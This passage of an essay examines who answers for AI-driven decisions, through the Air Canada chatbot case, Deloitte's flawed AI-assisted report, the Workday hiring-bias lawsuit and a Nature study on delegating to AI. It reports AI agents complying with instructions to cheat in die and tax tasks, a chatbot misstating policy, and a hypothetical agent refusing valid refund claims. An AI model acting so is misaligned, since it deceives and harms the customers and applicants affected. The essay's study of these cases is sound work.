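| Who could have caught it first | Air Canada, by testing the chatbot against its own policy | The staff who wrote and approved the report |
| Who noticed | The customer, when he couldn't get his money | An academic, after publication |
| What explanation followed | Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked | Deloitte disclosed its use of AI, but not how the errors got past its staff |
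| Who paid | Air Canada | Deloitte repaid part of its fee, and the government bore the rest |

In both cases, a company paid because it owed another party a duty, under general law or a contract, and that party could prove what had gone wrong. Deloitte had people making the decisions, but that didn't prevent its errors and wasn't the reason the firm was answerable.

The cases differ more in who is to blame. Deloitte's staff had the skill and authority to check the references, and finding out whether a book exists takes a minute or two. If they also had a reasonable deadline, they were not in a moral crumple zone. Nobody at Air Canada saw the chatbot's answer before Moffatt did, so any blame belongs to whoever released the chatbot without testing it adequately.

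These two cases are known because somebody persisted. Moffatt pursued a few hundred dollars for more than a year, which most customers wouldn't do, and most consultants' reports don't have a reader who checks the footnotes as Rudge did.

### Suppliers who say they decided nothing

When an employer rents an AI system, the supplier and the employer can each blame the other. An American court is considering how far the supplier is liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

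In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. One of her reasons, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), was that employers could otherwise escape liability by outsourcing discriminatory screening to a supplier that the law didn't reach.

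Workday says its tools don't make hiring decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company described itself to the court as a software vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It added that two companies had built the three features at issue, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. SCHUFA made much the same defence. If Workday's description is accurate, it also shows how an accountability gap can form, since a rejected applicant can't tell whether a feature's design, its training data or the employer's settings caused the rejection.

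The court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. This year's rulings have mostly determined what the applicants can argue and which evidence they can use:

- On 1 June, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed even for applicants and jobs elsewhere, as well as a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to screen people out. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
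- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that applicants can use federal age-discrimination law to challenge software that disadvantages older people, even without proof of intent.
- On 10 November, Workday asked her not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a hearing on the group claiming age discrimination is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, those applicants would have to sue one by one, and few could afford to. The court could therefore accept that a supplier can be liable but still leave most of those affected with no practical way to get compensation.

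Holding the supplier liable doesn't excuse the employer. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also use an AI agent to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

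One study, with about 600 people, compared reporting the rolls oneself with three ways of delegating the reports to a machine:

| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following the participant's explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples the participant chose | About half |
| A machine given a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

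People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it, such as by turning a dial towards "profit" rather than writing "report a six when you see a two". This was also true when people could choose whether to delegate.

In other studies, participants gave written instructions to human or AI agents. When told to cheat fully, AI agents complied in 93% of cases in the die task and 61% in a tax game, compared with 42% and 26% for human agents. Explicitly forbidding the AI agents to cheat in the specific task reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

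The stakes in these studies were small, and newer models may refuse more often. The studies are also weak evidence about co-pilots, since nobody reviewed an AI's draft before it took effect. But a manager who tells an AI agent to "cut refunds by 20%" is much like someone turning the dial. If the agent starts refusing valid claims, she can say she never asked for that, and she may believe it. A worker given the same order might object, or at least remember who gave it.

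### What nobody has counted

There is very little direct evidence on which model more often leaves someone answerable. The work from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of legal analysis, taxonomies, interviews and individual disputes. None of it compares similar decisions made by people using AI and by AI alone to measure how often the person harmed got an explanation, compensation or a fair allocation of blame.

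Lawsuits are an unreliable way to find out when AI hiring decisions go wrong. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, but Claims Journal reports little litigation, possibly because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI. The lack of lawsuits could mean that the systems work well or that their mistakes go unnoticed.

A large bank could compare the two models by having an outsider trace 500 complaints about decisions made by officers with AI and 500 about similar decisions made by AI alone. The models would probably differ least on compensation, since the bank is usually liable either way. They might differ more on explanation, where officers would have an advantage only if they had really considered the cases they signed.

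### Owners, records, appeals and contracts

Organisations can do several things to make sure that somebody answers, under either model.

Organisations can name an owner for each kind of decision. For a co-pilot, this may be the officer who signs off the decision, provided she has what she needs to review it. For an AI agent, it should be the manager who set its limits and can switch it off. If the organisation instead named the supervisor who watches the dashboard, she would take the blame for decisions she has little control over. When the manager leaves, the organisation has to name a successor, or the agent will have no owner within a year or two.

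The owner can explain a decision only if the organisation recorded it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes "decision journals", which hold the AI's inputs, reasoning and actions, the rules in force, and any human approval or correction. For the café's loan, the bank should also keep the version of the model, the unedited draft, the officer's reasons for accepting or changing it, and how long she had the file open. Recording the time would protect customers by exposing reviews that take 1.2 seconds, and protect staff by showing if a manager had left the officer no time to do better. The AI's stated reasoning is less reliable, so the bank should be able to run the case again with one fact changed to see whether the answer changes.

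A right to contest helps only the people who use it. In the earlier example, the bank's AI wrongly refused 71 loans per thousand applications. If a tenth of those 71 applicants appeal and officers correct 80% of the wrong refusals they review, about six applicants get their loans. If the bank gives every rejected applicant the main reason for the refusal and a simple way to reply, and half of the 71 appeal, the number rises to about 28. The other 43 still go without a loan, so the bank also needs to check some refusals that nobody has disputed.

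Contracts determine how much of the cost the bank can pass to its supplier. Suppose the supplier changes its model without warning, and the bank makes 40 bad loans before anyone notices, losing $20,000 on each, or $800,000 in total. Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the bank pays $50,000 a year under such a contract, it would bear the other $750,000. It could negotiate a higher limit for faults the supplier knew about, advance notice of changes to the model, and access to logs and test results. The privilege ruling in the Workday case is a good reason to get the test results before there is a dispute.

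A small shop will probably have to accept a large AI company's standard terms, and its best protection is a cap on the agent's spending.
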